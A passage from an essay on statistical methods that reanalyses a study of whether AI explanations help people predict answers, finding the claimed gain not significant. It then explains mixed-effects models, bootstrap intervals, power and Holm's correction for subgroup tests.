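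If all the predictions were independent, the standard error would be 2.6 points for each figure and 3.7 points for the gain. The 95% interval for the gain would run from −5 to +9 points, and it would include zero even with 700 predictions per phase.

But the second phase used the same items, apparently with the same volunteers, which could make the estimate more precise because only predictions that changed between right and wrong would count. The breakdown by kind of follow-up shows a net improvement of eight predictions across four kinds and a net loss of one on the follow-ups by GPT-3.5, so at least nine predictions must have changed. If exactly nine did, the split is eight to one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 3.9% of the time, just passing the usual 5% test. With one more change in each direction, the figure is 6.5%, and it rises with every further pair.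 The result is therefore significant only if no improvement and loss canceled out within any kind of follow-up, which is hard to believe of 28 people answering 350 questions twice.

Clustering makes the estimates even less precise. The seven follow-ups to a question share one starting answer and one explanation, and each volunteer made about a dozen predictions per phase. If the accuracies of follow-ups to the same question have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error of each figure grows from 2.6 to 3.3 points, even without accounting for clustering by volunteer.

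So the published figures don't show that the gain is different from zero, although Hong and Roth claim in the abstract that explanations consistently improve accuracy for humans. They acknowledge that their small sample limits the power to detect small effects. Because participants always saw the explanations second, even a reliable gain could be due to a second look at the question. But their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on the five-point scale, which is far too much to be chance even with 28 people.

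A study would need about 2,000 paired predictions on independent items to detect a true gain of two percentage points with 80% power, if one in ten predictions changes between right and wrong from one condition to the other. With a separate group for each condition, it would need about 9,200 predictions per group.

### The analysis to run

The data file should have one row per prediction, with columns for the forecaster, the item, its group and the condition. A mixed model then estimates the average effect and the variation between forecasters and items together. For a study of explanations it could be

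$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct})=\beta_0+u_f+v_i+(\beta_1+s_f+t_i)\,x$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $x$ is 1 with an explanation and −1 without. The terms $u_f$ and $v_i$ let forecasters differ in skill and items in difficulty, while $s_f$ and $t_i$ let the explanation help some people and some items more than others. The researcher wants to know whether $\beta_1$ differs from zero. Follow-ups to the same question need another pair of terms for that question. Judd and colleagues warn against a common mistake, which is to tell the software that items are nested within forecasters when everyone saw the same ones. That amounts to ignoring the variation between items.

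A bootstrap is easier to explain and works for any score. The researcher draws forecasters at random with replacement, as many as the study had, and does the same with the items. She then recalculates the result from the drawn forecasters' predictions on the drawn items, counting repeats. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which tends to be slightly too wide, a safer error than being too narrow. If some items are related, she should draw them as whole groups, and if she sampled by strata, she should draw within each stratum. She should also recalculate the simple rule's score in every round, so that the interval for a skill score includes the uncertainty in both the forecasters' score and the rule's.

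Testing subgroups requires a further correction. With seven kinds of follow-up and no real effect in any of them, seven independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 30% of the time. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Hong and Roth's largest subgroup gain, six points on follow-ups with added facts, would not pass. It amounts to three predictions out of 50, and if only those three predictions changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four.
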